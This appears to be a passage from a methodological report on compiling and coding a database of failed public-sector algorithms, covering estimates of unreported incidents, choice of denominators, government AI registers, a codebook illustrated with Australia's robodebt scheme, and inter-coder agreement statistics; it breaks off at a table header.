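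*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) is a closer parallel. It estimates the number of unreported deadly incidents and the number of unreported deaths, using data on which reporting systems recorded each known incident and how many people died in it. A database of algorithm failures would also need separate estimates of missing cases and people affected, since a missing case could involve one claimant or 20,000.

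No one appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate for algorithm incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 epidemiology paper on the method but don't use it. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) gives 905 incidents for AIAAIC and 657 for AIID in May 2024, but the estimate also depends on how many incidents appear in both databases. The formula would give a total of about 2,000 incidents if they shared 300, and about 5,900 if they shared 100.

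Allmendinger and colleagues did much of the matching when they merged AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into 9,001 incidents, but using their data for capture–recapture would be risky. They told their language model to keep records apart when in doubt, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed one only leaves a duplicate. That rule is sensible for building a collection, but it makes the overlap too small and the estimated total too high. Some of the records they merged shared an AIID number, which suggests that some editors had already seen AIID's entry. All three databases also rely mostly on English-language reporting, as Jiao and colleagues point out, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

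A small, planned study would be more convincing. Two people could independently search for failures of British benefit systems between 2018 and 2025, one using only newspapers and the other only tribunal decisions and audit reports. A third could then match the cases by hand. The resulting estimate of the total number of failures would probably still be too low, but it would apply to a defined set of systems and years.

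### Bounds when nobody knows the reporting rate

Without a second list, a compiler can still work out the range of rates that the evidence allows. Economists call this partial identification, and Srivastava and Sah suggest applying Charles Manski's version of it to incident databases. Suppose an agency has checked 100,000 claimants for fraud and a database records 40 of its wrongful accusations.

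| Share of wrongful accusations that reach the database | Actual number | Rate per 1,000 claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 80 | 0.8 |
| 4.8% | about 830 | 8.3 |
| 1% | 4,000 | 40 |
| Unknown | 40 to 100,000 | 0.4 to 1,000 |

The 4.8 per cent is the share of consumer fraud victims in the United States who complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. It comes from research that Mengesha and colleagues quote, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017. Wrongly accused claimants might complain more often, because the agency is demanding money from them, but few complaints reach a newspaper.

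The last row is useless as an estimate, but it is all that the 40 cases support without an assumption about reporting. A compiler should therefore publish the assumption next to the rate, as in "between 0.4 and 8.3 per 1,000, if at least one accusation in 21 gets recorded", so that critics can challenge the claim.

Comparing two agencies requires a weaker assumption. Suppose a second agency also checked 100,000 claimants and has 100 recorded accusations. Its true accusation rate is higher than the first agency's unless its accusations are at least 2.5 times as likely to be recorded. A compiler might reasonably rule out such a large difference in recording between two neighbouring counties with the same local newspaper, but not between a capital city and a rural district.

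A random check of the agency's files would narrow the range much more than further news searches. If reviewers pick 400 files at random and find two wrongful accusations, the best estimate is 5 per 1,000, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.6 to 18. That range is still wide, but it doesn't depend on guessing how many victims went to the press. The agency would have to open its files, and reviewers would have to be able to recognise a wrongful accusation from their contents.

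### Choosing what to divide by

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that the choice of denominator also affects who looks responsible. In a hospital, the same harm gives a different rate depending on whether one divides the number of harmed patients by the outputs an AI system produced, by the decisions in which a clinician responded to its advice, or by the patient visits in which it was running.

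The same is true of benefits. Suppose the agency with 40 wrongful accusations scored 100,000 claimants, flagged 2,000 and formally accused 500. It wrongly accused 0.04 per cent of the people it scored, but 8 per cent of its accusations were wrong. An agency would probably quote the lower figure and a claimant's lawyer the higher one. Both figures are correct, and a database with fields for all three denominators lets readers choose which to use. Santoro also wants denominators broken down by race, gender and other characteristics, because a low overall rate can hide a high one for a particular group.

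Without a denominator, one disaster can make failure look almost inevitable. Srivastava and Sah discuss Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They assume that the firm could have lost $500 million and that a failure had a 90 per cent chance of causing harm, and calculate from the actual loss that the software release had a 98 per cent chance of failing. But the size of one loss can't show how often releases fail. That requires a count of the earlier releases that went well.

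### Official registers

Government registers of automated systems are the obvious place to look for a denominator. They count systems rather than decisions, so they suit withdrawal rates better than harm rates. A single entry may be a tool for ten office workers or a model that scores every claimant in the country.

| Register | Size | Do retired systems stay visible? | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
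| Netherlands: Algorithm Register | 1,421 descriptions, April 2026 | Yes, if the organisation marks them "out of use" instead of deleting them | Agencies are still adding old systems; some fields are empty |
| United Kingdom: Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | 33 records in January 2025, more since | The form has a "retired" option | Councils need not take part |
| Canada: federal AI register | 409 systems | Too new to show a pattern | No provinces or cities |
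| United States: federal AI inventory | 3,611 uses for 2025 | For one year, after which agencies may drop them | No defence, intelligence, states or cities |

The Dutch Algorithm Register probably suits a database of public-sector failures best, because it includes systems that only follow written rules, so a system like robodebt would belong in it. One entry describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first.

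Growth in the Algorithm Register can distort trends in the failure rate. According to its *Dashboard* (2026), the register had 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 and 1,421 nine months later. If the number of failures had stayed the same, the failure rate per registered system would have fallen by 27 per cent, even if agencies had not started using anything new. Much of the growth probably comes from agencies registering systems they already used. The Ministerie van EZ, the economic affairs ministry, wanted each of its organisations to publish all its high-risk AI systems and one other influential algorithm by the end of 2025, and the rest by March 2026. Official progress figures can also leave bodies out. Struycken, a state secretary at the justice ministry, excluded independent supervisors from the ministry's count because they register their own systems. Published entries can be incomplete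 too, and one municipal entry has "Field not filled in" under impact assessment.

The British government made its transparency standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Almost a year later, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records, far too few to cover everything departments were using. The rule applies to tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly, with exemptions for matters such as national security. It does not apply to councils, so the register could not have provided a denominator for the local authorities that dropped risk-based verification of benefit claims.

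Canada's register is more systematic, with one row per system. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) analysed its 409 systems from 42 federal departments and agencies, which range from early projects to tools in full use. It examined how departments describe their systems and did not check whether the descriptions were accurate or whether any systems were missing. The best way to find withdrawals in a register this new is to save a dated copy of every edition and see which rows disappear.

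### A withdrawal rate for the US government

The US federal inventory is the only one of the four that allows a rough estimate of the withdrawal rate, because agencies must report what they have stopped using. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a retired use as one that was in the agency's inventory the year before and has since ended. The agency must list it as retired once and can then leave it out.

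ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives the 2025 total as 3,611 uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that about 9 per cent of these, or roughly 325, were retired. By OMB's definition, the retired uses all came from the previous year's list, so the withdrawal rate is 325 out of the 2,133 uses in the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), or about 15 per cent in a year. The 9 per cent figure is too low as a withdrawal rate because the 3,611 include many new uses that have had little time to fail.

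This is a minimum if agencies applied the definition correctly, because they may also have dropped uses without marking them as retired. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched uses between the two years by agency and name, because some agencies had not kept the same identification numbers, and found just over 1,000 matches. Roughly 1,100 uses from 2024 therefore have no obvious match in 2025. If agencies had abandoned all of them, and the 325 retired uses were all among the matched ones, the rate would be about 67 per cent. The true rate is surely much lower, because agencies rename and combine their entries, but the published data don't show how much lower.

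The rate also leaves out any system that an agency started and stopped between two inventories. Retirement is not necessarily failure, since an agency might have replaced a working tool with a better one or finished the project it was for. A compiler could take a random sample of 50 retired uses and write to each agency to ask why it stopped. The replies might take a long time, but the compiler would learn more about ordinary withdrawals than from another search of the news.

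The inventory is less reliable as a measure of growth. NASA's count rose from 18 uses in 2024 to 425 in 2025, more than a quarter of the government-wide increase, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that a change in reporting caused the rise. Agencies can also declare 20 kinds of everyday use, such as transcribing meetings, without listing each one. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022, and two agencies had listed things that turned out not to be AI. More recently, Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the "high-impact" uses in operation in 2025 lacked some required information about managing risk.

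The largest gap for a database of failures is below the federal level. The American and Canadian inventories cover only federal agencies, not city police forces or state unemployment agencies, so they provide no denominator for PredPol, MiDAS or many of the other North American systems on the list of 61.

### Asking a question the data might answer

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for evidence this uneven. The analyst first asks a monitoring question in a fixed form: how many harmful events happen in a given period among certain subjects who have some opportunity to be harmed? The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how fast each has changed.

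The method sorts evidence into four tiers. The best is a direct count from an authoritative source, followed by an estimate that combines several indirect sources, and then a range from experts. In the fourth tier, the experts can't agree or their range covers more than a factor of 100, and the analyst gives no estimate. Incident databases mainly supply a minimum for the harm. The result deserves only as much confidence as the weaker of the two estimates.

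A problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per unit of exposure are both rising. It is "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per unit is falling, even though total harm may still be growing. It is "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per unit is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. A simulation varies the estimates within the analyst's margins of error and gives a probability for each label, including "unclassifiable".

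The data on self-driving cars are good enough to estimate a crash rate. US regulators received 537 relevant crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars' mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles. The method gives "mitigating" a 91 per cent probability.

The result is different in their public-sector case, which concerns how many people US state and local police wrongly arrest each year because facial recognition misidentified them, among all those arrested on leads from the technology. A language model found six matching AIID incidents in 2022 and six in 2024. Its estimate from these incidents was six wrongful arrests in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024. A list by the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, has two documented cases in each of those years. The AIID estimates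 therefore suggest a steep rise, while the ACLU list suggests no change. The question was also about 2024 and 2025, so neither comparison covers the right period.

The exposure figures are also weak. Nobody has a national count of arrests that followed a facial recognition match, so Mengesha and colleagues used the share of places where police have the technology. The last survey found it in 54 of 268 cities in 2020. They projected earlier growth forward and estimated a share of 27 per cent for 2024 (range 20 to 41) and 32 per cent for 2025 (range 25 to 56). Even an exact share would be a poor substitute for a count of arrests, because it doesn't change when a department doubles its searches.

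They rightly call the case unclassifiable. Experts or a legal duty to disclose might eventually settle the national question, but a compiler could make progress sooner by asking about one city. Detroit's police have to report their facial recognition searches to a civilian oversight board, so a compiler studying Detroit would at least start with the number of searches as a denominator.

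## Coding the cases so that they can be compared

Once compilers have found their cases, they need a codebook, a set of written rules for choosing the value of each field in a record. The rules settle ambiguous questions in advance, such as whether software "decides" a claim if a caseworker can overrule it. Otherwise coders will answer differently, and a chart of automated decisions will partly reflect who coded which cases.

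The codebook below uses one record per deployment.

| Field | Values | Rule for awkward cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Name of the public body | If several share a system, name the one that acted on its results |
| Developer | Name; in-house, company, university or mixed | Do not assume "in-house" because no source names a supplier |
| Service area | Welfare, policing, child protection, immigration, education, health, other | Code the system's purpose, not the agency's |
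| Country and level | National, regional or local | Use the level that chose the system, even if another paid |
| Technique | Hand-written rules, statistical score, machine learning, generative model | Ignore the word "AI" in a headline |
| Role in the decision | Informs staff, acts if staff approve, acts unless staff object, acts alone | Prefer evidence of practice to official policy |
| Stage reached | Planned, tested on old files, piloted on real people, in full use | Code the furthest stage |
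| People affected | Lowest and highest figures | Keep people scored, flagged and harmed apart |
| Type of harm | Money, liberty, health, family life, privacy, discrimination, other legal rights | Choose all that apply |
| Severity | Reversible, lasting, fatal | Code the worst documented harm and how many people suffered it |
| Dates | First warning, start, first harm, each pause, stop | Enter "2014" if that is all the source supports |
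| Who raised the alarm | Staff, claimant, journalist, campaigner, auditor, court | Separate who noticed from who made it public |
| Official response | Denied, reviewed, changed, paused, stopped | Keep a dated list |
| Remedy | Correction, refund, compensation, apology | Separate what officials promised from what they paid |
| Evidence | Source and strength | Fill in for every value above |

Several of these rules exist because sources use the same word for different things. A news story may say that a fraud model "affected" 60,000 people, which could mean everyone it scored, everyone it flagged or everyone who lost money. The coder should record which group the number counts, or enter "unclear" if the story doesn't explain it.

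The system's role is harder to code, because policy and practice can differ. The four levels in the table follow *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), the OECD's proposal for a standard incident report. Durham police said that their Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) only ever assisted the custody officer, which puts it at the lowest level. That statement doesn't show how often officers disagreed with its predictions. An officer who always follows a score provides little safeguard, so a field for how often staff overruled the system is worth adding, even if it stays empty in most records.

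Three grades of evidence are probably enough. Strong evidence comes from a court or inquiry that saw the agency's files, or from the agency's own records of routine facts. A press report that cites documents is moderate evidence, and an unsupported allegation or the coder's own inference is weak. The grade should apply to each coded value rather than to a whole document. For example, a press release is strong evidence of what an agency said about stopping a system, but weak evidence of why the agency stopped it.

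### Why "unknown" is not "none"

An empty cell could mean the coder never looked, the sources had no information, the agency refused to answer, or the question didn't apply. Each of these reasons needs its own value. "None" should require positive evidence, such as an audit that tested for discrimination and didn't find any.

Suppose a database lists 40 fraud-detection systems. Sources confirm that caseworkers checked the flags in 10 of them and that nobody did in 5, but there is no information about the other 25. If the coder enters "none" for those 25, then 30 of the 40 systems, or 75 per cent, would appear to have had no human check. Leaving them out gives 5 of 15, or 33 per cent. The sources support only a range, from 5 of 40 (12.5 per cent) to 30 of 40 (75 per cent), and users can calculate it later only if the database distinguishes missing information from a confirmed lack of checks.

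Six fields in the OECD's framework are checkboxes. A person reporting an incident ticks a box if, for example, the incident was linked to the system's training data or harmed human rights. An unticked box could mean either "no" or "unknown". Outsiders rarely see a government system's training data, so they would usually leave that box empty, and a count of ticks would understate how often incidents were linked to training data. Offering "yes", "no" and "unknown" as options would separate the two meanings and take no longer to fill in.

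### What the existing schemes are for

The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts two sets of fields that other researchers can apply to its incidents. The first, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has 70 fields and is designed to describe harm. It separates tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm, which usually depends on social norms. A debt that someone paid but did not owe is tangible, and a loss of privacy is usually intangible. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that coders often can't tell whether an intangible harm happened or only might have. This uncertainty is a problem for rights cases like SyRI.

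The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is designed to find technical causes. Its 18 fields cover what a system was for, how it worked and what went wrong. Coders label each answer "known" or "potential", copy the passage they relied on and explain their reasoning. If a newspaper reports that a fraud model used machine learning, the coder labels the method "known". A coder who suspects that the training data was biased can enter that as a "potential" failure, and someone with access to an audit can later confirm or remove it.

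These labels are worth copying into any codebook. The rest of GMF suits government cases less well, because it classifies technical failures, and a government system can do serious harm while working as its designers intended. Detailed coding is also slow. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, AIID had more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET codes and 188 had GMF codes.

AIAAIC's categories are better for finding cases than for explaining them. Its public spreadsheet covers basic facts about each case, and Chappidi and Singh used the "response" field to search for abandoned systems. AIAAIC's founder and other researchers have proposed a harm taxonomy for a general audience, whose categories range from loss of personal autonomy to environmental damage. But AIAAIC's data on impacts are not public, so outsiders can't easily check how it applies such categories.

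The OECD's 29 criteria are meant to let countries exchange reports. Perset and colleagues started with 88 candidate criteria from four existing schemes, kept ten that appeared in at least three schemes, and added 19 to fill gaps. Only seven are mandatory: the title, a description, the system's link to the incident, details of the person reporting it, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, country and organisation are optional, so a complete report might not identify the government responsible. The framework also records developers and deployers in the same field.

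The OECD's framework records withdrawal only as "ceasing", one of several actions an organisation can report, and has no field for the reason. Perset and colleagues expect others to adapt the framework and make more fields mandatory. A public-sector compiler could therefore keep the OECD's names for shared fields, require the deployer, country and date, and add separate fields for withdrawal.

### Why a system was withdrawn

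If a record has only one field for the reason officials stopped a system, coders will use it for three different facts. The underlying fault is what was wrong with the system. The trigger is the event that led officials to act when they did. The stated reason is what officials said when they stopped the system, or when asked about it later. Redden and colleagues' case entries show how much these can differ.

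| System | Underlying fault | Trigger | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office visa ranking | Alleged discrimination by nationality | A court challenge that was about to be heard | The department would review and redesign its processes |
| Gladsaxe model, Denmark (finding vulnerable children) | Critics objected to the profiling of families | News of a municipal data leak | Municipalities were not equipped to look after such data |
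| PredPol, Los Angeles | Alleged bias against Black and Latino residents | Disputed | Covid-19 had strained the budget |
| HART, Durham | Overestimated how many people were high-risk | Unknown | The model "was no longer being supported" |
| NeoFace Reveal, Ottawa (facial recognition) | Unknown | End of a three-month pilot | None given |

In Los Angeles, the police chief cited budget pressure, which may well have been a real reason, but a campaigner from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition credited the group's organising. Someone who reads only the chief's explanation would file the case under cost. The record should include both accounts and who gave them.

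In Durham, a 2016 validation study found that HART was better at identifying low-risk offenders than high-risk ones. Its designers accepted some overestimates of risk to avoid missing dangerous people. The police kept using the tool until 2020 and did not mention accuracy when they explained why they had dropped it. The coder can record the overestimates as a known weakness, but has no evidence that they led the police to drop the tool.

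Dates can also rule out an apparent trigger. In March 2019 the Los Angeles police department's inspector general published a critical audit of the department's data-driven programs, including LASER. In April the department announced that it had dropped LASER, and its spokesman said the data had been inconsistent. But according to the news site MuckRock, the police had already suspended LASER in August 2018 without telling the public, so the audit's publication could have triggered the announcement but not the suspension. The prospect of an audit might have contributed to the suspension, but showing that would require separate evidence.

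A strict rule for each field prevents most of these errors. Coders should enter a fault only if a test, audit, court or similarly informed source identified it. They should enter an event as a trigger only if it happened before the decision and a source connects the two. The source is needed because almost every withdrawal follows a critical article. The stated reason should be a direct quotation with the speaker and date. If officials gave several reasons, coders should enter them all.

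Some systems end without any fault. Sunderland's council let its contract for a Palantir data system run out in 2019 and said it wanted to become "self-sufficient" by building its own. Redden and colleagues could not tell whether the council had planned this from the start. Coders need a value for an ordinary end of contract, or they will feel obliged to find something wrong with every system that stopped.

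### Recoding the reasons in the 61-system study

The table gives the number of withdrawals that Redden and colleagues linked to each of ten factors. The last column shows where each factor would go in the codebook.

| Factor | Systems | Share of the 61 | Field in the codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% | Fault if someone tested the system, otherwise stated reason |
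| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 | 43% | Who raised the alarm |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% | Who raised the alarm |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% | Trigger, if it came first |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% | Fault or stated reason |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% | Who raised the alarm, and sometimes trigger |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% | Trigger |
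| Procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% | Fault or stated reason |
| Other | 5 | 8% | Depends on the case |
| Company stopped supplying the system | 3 | 5% | Who made the decision |

The factors add up to 147, about 2.4 per system, so the percentages add up to 241. A pie chart of the 147 would show effectiveness as 21 per cent, although it played a part in half the withdrawals. The counts also don't show that effectiveness mattered more than media coverage, because the two often describe different parts of the same story. If a newspaper reveals that a system makes mistakes, and the agency then tests it and decides that it doesn't work, the case counts under both.

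The wording of a factor can change its total. The table lists 31 withdrawals under a government decision about effectiveness, but the study's discussion reports concerns about effectiveness and accuracy in 32. The extra case may be an error, or someone outside government may have raised the concern. A codebook should specify whose concerns count toward each factor.

Redden and colleagues coded the factors for the full list from published material, and warn that the influence of media coverage was especially hard to establish. Recoding cannot show whether any of the factors caused withdrawals.

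"Legal action" needs the most recoding because it combines lawsuits with laws. Nine of its 19 cases are city ordinances that banned facial recognition or predictive policing. That count is uncertain because one entry in the study lists twelve cities that banned facial recognition and another covers Santa Cruz's ban on predictive policing. But Redden and colleagues counted ten legal challenges separately, so that figure doesn't depend on the number of ordinances.

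The study doesn't list the ten systems together, but its case entries suggest they are the following. Sorting them by when each one stopped shows how the law's role differed from case to case.

| When the system stopped | Systems |
|---|---|
| After a court ruled against it | SyRI; Michigan's matching of food-aid recipients with arrest warrants; Poland's scoring of unemployed people; facial recognition at two French schools; number-plate recognition in Slovenia |
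| While a case was under way | Robodebt; MiDAS; the Home Office's visa ranking; Houston's scoring of teachers |
| Before the case | Indiana's automated welfare applications |

Indiana cancelled its contract with IBM in 2009 after complaints about lost documents and wrongful refusals, and the cancellation led to a court fight with the company over money. The count for "legal action" therefore falls from 19 cases to ten if the term means lawsuits and formal legal complaints, to nine if these had to come before the system was stopped, and to five if a court had to rule first. A researcher could defend any of these definitions, but a reader who sees only "legal action: 19" may assume that judges stopped 19 systems.

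The recoding also changes which services seem most exposed to legal action. Of the original 19 cases, ten are in policing and justice and six are in welfare. Removing the nine ordinances leaves ten cases, of which six are in welfare and only one is in policing and justice. People who lose benefits can often show a court what they lost, which may be why they sue more often than people whose street gets extra patrols because of a forecast.

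### A full record: Australia's robodebt

Robodebt is a good test of the codebook because few failures have left so much evidence. The main source is the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel people to testify. The inquiry received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard from 115 witnesses. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people referred by the inquiry, summarises the inquiry's findings and adds its own. Services Australia, the agency that now runs the benefits system, has published the scheme's various names. *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024), by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, summarises the apology and the cancelled debts.

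The averaging error could be large. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly report no earnings. The software would divide the total by 26 and assume they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, which added up to A$13,000 over the time they were on benefits. Unless they could prove otherwise, the department would treat that A$13,000 as undeclared income and demand back the benefits it thought it had overpaid.

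| Field | Value | Source | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Department of Human Services, now Services Australia | National Anti-Corruption Commission | Strong |
| Developer | The department designed the scheme; any outside software suppliers not checked | National Anti-Corruption Commission | Strong for the design |
| Service, country and level | Welfare; Australia; national | National Anti-Corruption Commission | Strong |
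| Technique | Hand-written rule | National Anti-Corruption Commission | Strong |
| Role in the decision | Acted alone in sending notices, which staff had previously checked | Redden and colleagues | Moderate |
| Stage reached | Full use after a pilot | National Anti-Corruption Commission | Strong |
| People affected | More than 400,000 or more than 500,000 | Press and government statements | Moderate |
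| Type of harm | Money, health, legal rights | National Anti-Corruption Commission; Redden and colleagues | Strong |
| First official warning | 2014, from the Department of Social Services | National Anti-Corruption Commission | Strong |
| Start | 2015 | Services Australia | Strong |
| Pause | January 2017, then resumed | National Anti-Corruption Commission | Strong |
| Stop | November 2019 | APRA; Redden and colleagues | Strong |
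| First public alarm | Public criticism by the end of 2016; first critic not checked | National Anti-Corruption Commission | Strong for the date |
| Remedy | Refunds, cancelled debts, compensation, apology | APRA; Redden and colleagues | Strong |
| Underlying fault | Averaging was often inaccurate and did not follow social security law | National Anti-Corruption Commission | Strong |
| Trigger | Government legal advice or a lawsuit | Sources differ | Moderate |
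| Stated reason | A refinement of the program | Minister's public comments | Strong for what he said |

The start date depends on what counts as the same system. Services Australia dates the first pilot to early 2015, when the scheme was called the PAYG Manual Intervention Process. It later became the Online Compliance Intervention, then Employment Income Confirmation and finally Check and Update Past Income. Redden and colleagues start their entry in 2016, when the department automated the notices. They report that the number of notices rose from 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Since the agency and purpose stayed the same, one record with a dated list of versions is better than four.

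The two figures for people affected by Robodebt may count different things. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government press statement, refers to more than 500,000 "victims" without defining the word. The record keeps both figures because an average would be meaningless.

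Severity is the most sensitive field. The Royal Commission heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts. A coder should record these deaths, along with how strongly the sources connect them to the scheme. Leaving them out would understate what families reported, but coding the case only as "fatal" would imply that the scheme was known to have caused the deaths.

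Sums of money can overlap too. Redden and colleagues list a A$721 million repayment and a A$1.2 billion class-action settlement. These should not be added together, because the settlement figure already included the refunds, along with cancelled debts and A$112 million in new compensation. The government agreed to a further A$475 million in September 2025. A single "amount paid" field could hold any of these figures, so the codebook should have separate fields for refunds, cancelled debts and compensation.

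The official response shows why evidence needs a date as well as a grade. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the national government, concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law. A coder working that year could reasonably have graded this as strong evidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation, and that another official had misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, while the plan was going to a Cabinet committee. The 2017 conclusion should stay in the record as a statement by the Ombudsman, but no longer as evidence that the scheme was lawful.

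Even the response to the inquiry takes care to code. The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, and Services Australia says that the government accepted, or accepted in principle, "all 56". The missing one is probably the last, which is unnumbered in the Royal Commission's list and calls for the repeal of a freedom-of-information exemption for Cabinet documents. Coding the response as "accepted all" would hide the omission of a proposal that could have made government failures easier to investigate.

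### Two fields where careful coders could differ

The first is the trigger. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the scheme continued until shortly after September 2019, when the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. Redden and colleagues write that a judge ruled the system unlawful in November 2019 and that the government paused it that month. In the press reports they link to, the government changed its policy on 19 November and the court case, brought by Deanna Amato, ended on 27 November. BTW Media puts these two events in the opposite order, but notes that the government consented to the court's orders, so the orders did not follow a contested trial.

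If the press dates are right, the court's orders can't have been the trigger, but the approaching case could have been. The government had already avoided one ruling. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the government dropped an A$40,000 debt against another claimant, Madeleine Masterton, after a government lawyer advised in March 2019 that she had a "very good" chance of winning. The scheme continued for another eight months.

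One coder could enter "government legal advice" as the trigger, because it was the last documented step before the decision. Another could enter "lawsuit", because the government might never have sought that advice if claimants had not sued. The codebook can settle this by defining the trigger as the event closest to the decision and providing a separate field for earlier pressures. The trigger is then the Solicitor-General's advice, and a researcher interested in lawsuits can still find the case.

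The second field is whether robodebt counts as AI. Both coders would agree that the software divided annual income by 26, but a coder who follows the OECD's current definition would probably answer no, and one who follows AIID's practice would answer yes. The Royal Commission avoided the problem by making its recommendations about automated decision-making. It also wanted agencies to publish their "business rules and algorithms" for experts to examine.

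A public-sector codebook can do the same by recording each system's technique instead of whether it counts as AI. Users who want only machine learning can filter for it. Excluding systems that are not AI can greatly reduce the total number of people harmed. Redden and colleagues cite reports that MiDAS falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud. In a list of only MiDAS and robodebt, excluding robodebt because it is not AI would remove more than 90 per cent of the people harmed.

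## Checking the coding and correcting the record

A codebook is reliable if two people who apply it separately to the same case get the same result. Compilers test this by double coding, in which two coders fill in the same fields for the same cases without seeing each other's answers. The share of answers that match is easy to calculate but overstates the codebook's reliability, because two coders who guessed would also agree some of the time.

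Suppose two coders decide whether caseworkers checked a system's results in each of 100 cases. Both say yes in 40 cases and both say no in 30. They split the other 30 evenly, so that in 15 only the first coder says yes and in 15 only the second does. They agree in 70 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Each coder said yes in 55 cases and no in 45. If they had given those answers at random, both would have said yes in 0.55 × 0.55, or 30.25 per cent, of cases and no in 0.45 × 0.45, or 20.25 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 50.5 per cent, and

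κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These coders achieved about 39 per cent of the agreement possible beyond chance. Even with 100 cases, the estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.21 to 0.58.

The correction matters most when one answer is rare. Suppose the coders are looking for deaths instead. Both record a death in one case and no death in 93, and each alone records a death in three of the other six. They agree in 94 per cent of cases, but kappa is only about 0.22, because they agreed on just one of the seven cases where either recorded a death. A compiler should publish both figures and the counts behind them.

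Choosing the agreement statistic before seeing the results also helps. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) used four language models to assess situation reports. Its plan required agreement of at least 0.7 with a human but did not specify the statistic. All four models passed on raw agreement, but only one passed on kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) measures disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

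Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the first example alpha is about 0.40, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is better when there are more than two coders, when not everyone codes every case, or when the values are ordered or numeric. A database with five volunteers who each code some of the cases will usually need it. For severity, alpha can count a disagreement between "reversible" and "fatal" as larger than one between "reversible" and "lasting". Weighted kappa can do this too, but only for two coders.

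There is no agreed pass mark. Krippendorff's convention is to draw firm conclusions only when alpha is above 0.80, and tentative ones when it is between 0.67 and 0.80. The 0.39 in the example would count as "fair" on a more lenient scale that many AI researchers use.

### Using disagreements to improve the codebook

Coders should measure agreement before they discuss their answers, since discussion can bring it to 100 per cent without making the rules clearer. They should then find the cause of each disagreement. If one coder overlooked a paragraph, the codebook doesn't need changing, but if both read the same paragraph and applied a rule differently, the rule needs rewriting. Coders could disagree in this way about robodebt's trigger until the codebook defined "trigger".

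After changing a rule, the coders need to recode the earlier cases and test the new wording on fresh ones, because a rule written to settle particular disagreements may not work on other cases. If coders still can't tell two categories apart after a couple of rounds, it is usually better to merge them.

Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on a random 150 of their 1,331 incidents involving children, before the two coders settled their differences. The coders had the most trouble distinguishing breaches of a setting's norms from failures to follow governance rules, and improper use from malicious use. Some choices were hard because each incident could have only one main failure. In one incident, a school weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun. The coders coded it as a reliability failure but also noted that nobody had to confirm the alert before armed police responded. Another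 coder could reasonably have chosen the lack of a required check as the main failure.

They call every finding based on the failure coding provisional, because their agreement on that coding was low. One such finding is that harm to children is associated more often with problems of setting, governance and misuse than with defects in the model. This finding may be more reliable than the separate counts, because the categories the coders confused most are all on the same side of the comparison.

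### Published agreement figures

Few projects that code AI incidents have published agreement figures. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to identify the work tasks involved in 286 incidents, and two researchers marked whether they agreed with its answers. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tested a set of tags for AI security incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) had two experts classify ten AIID incidents. Mengesha and colleagues asked people which AIID incidents matched two of their monitoring questions.

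| Source | What the coders judged | Between people | Between a model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
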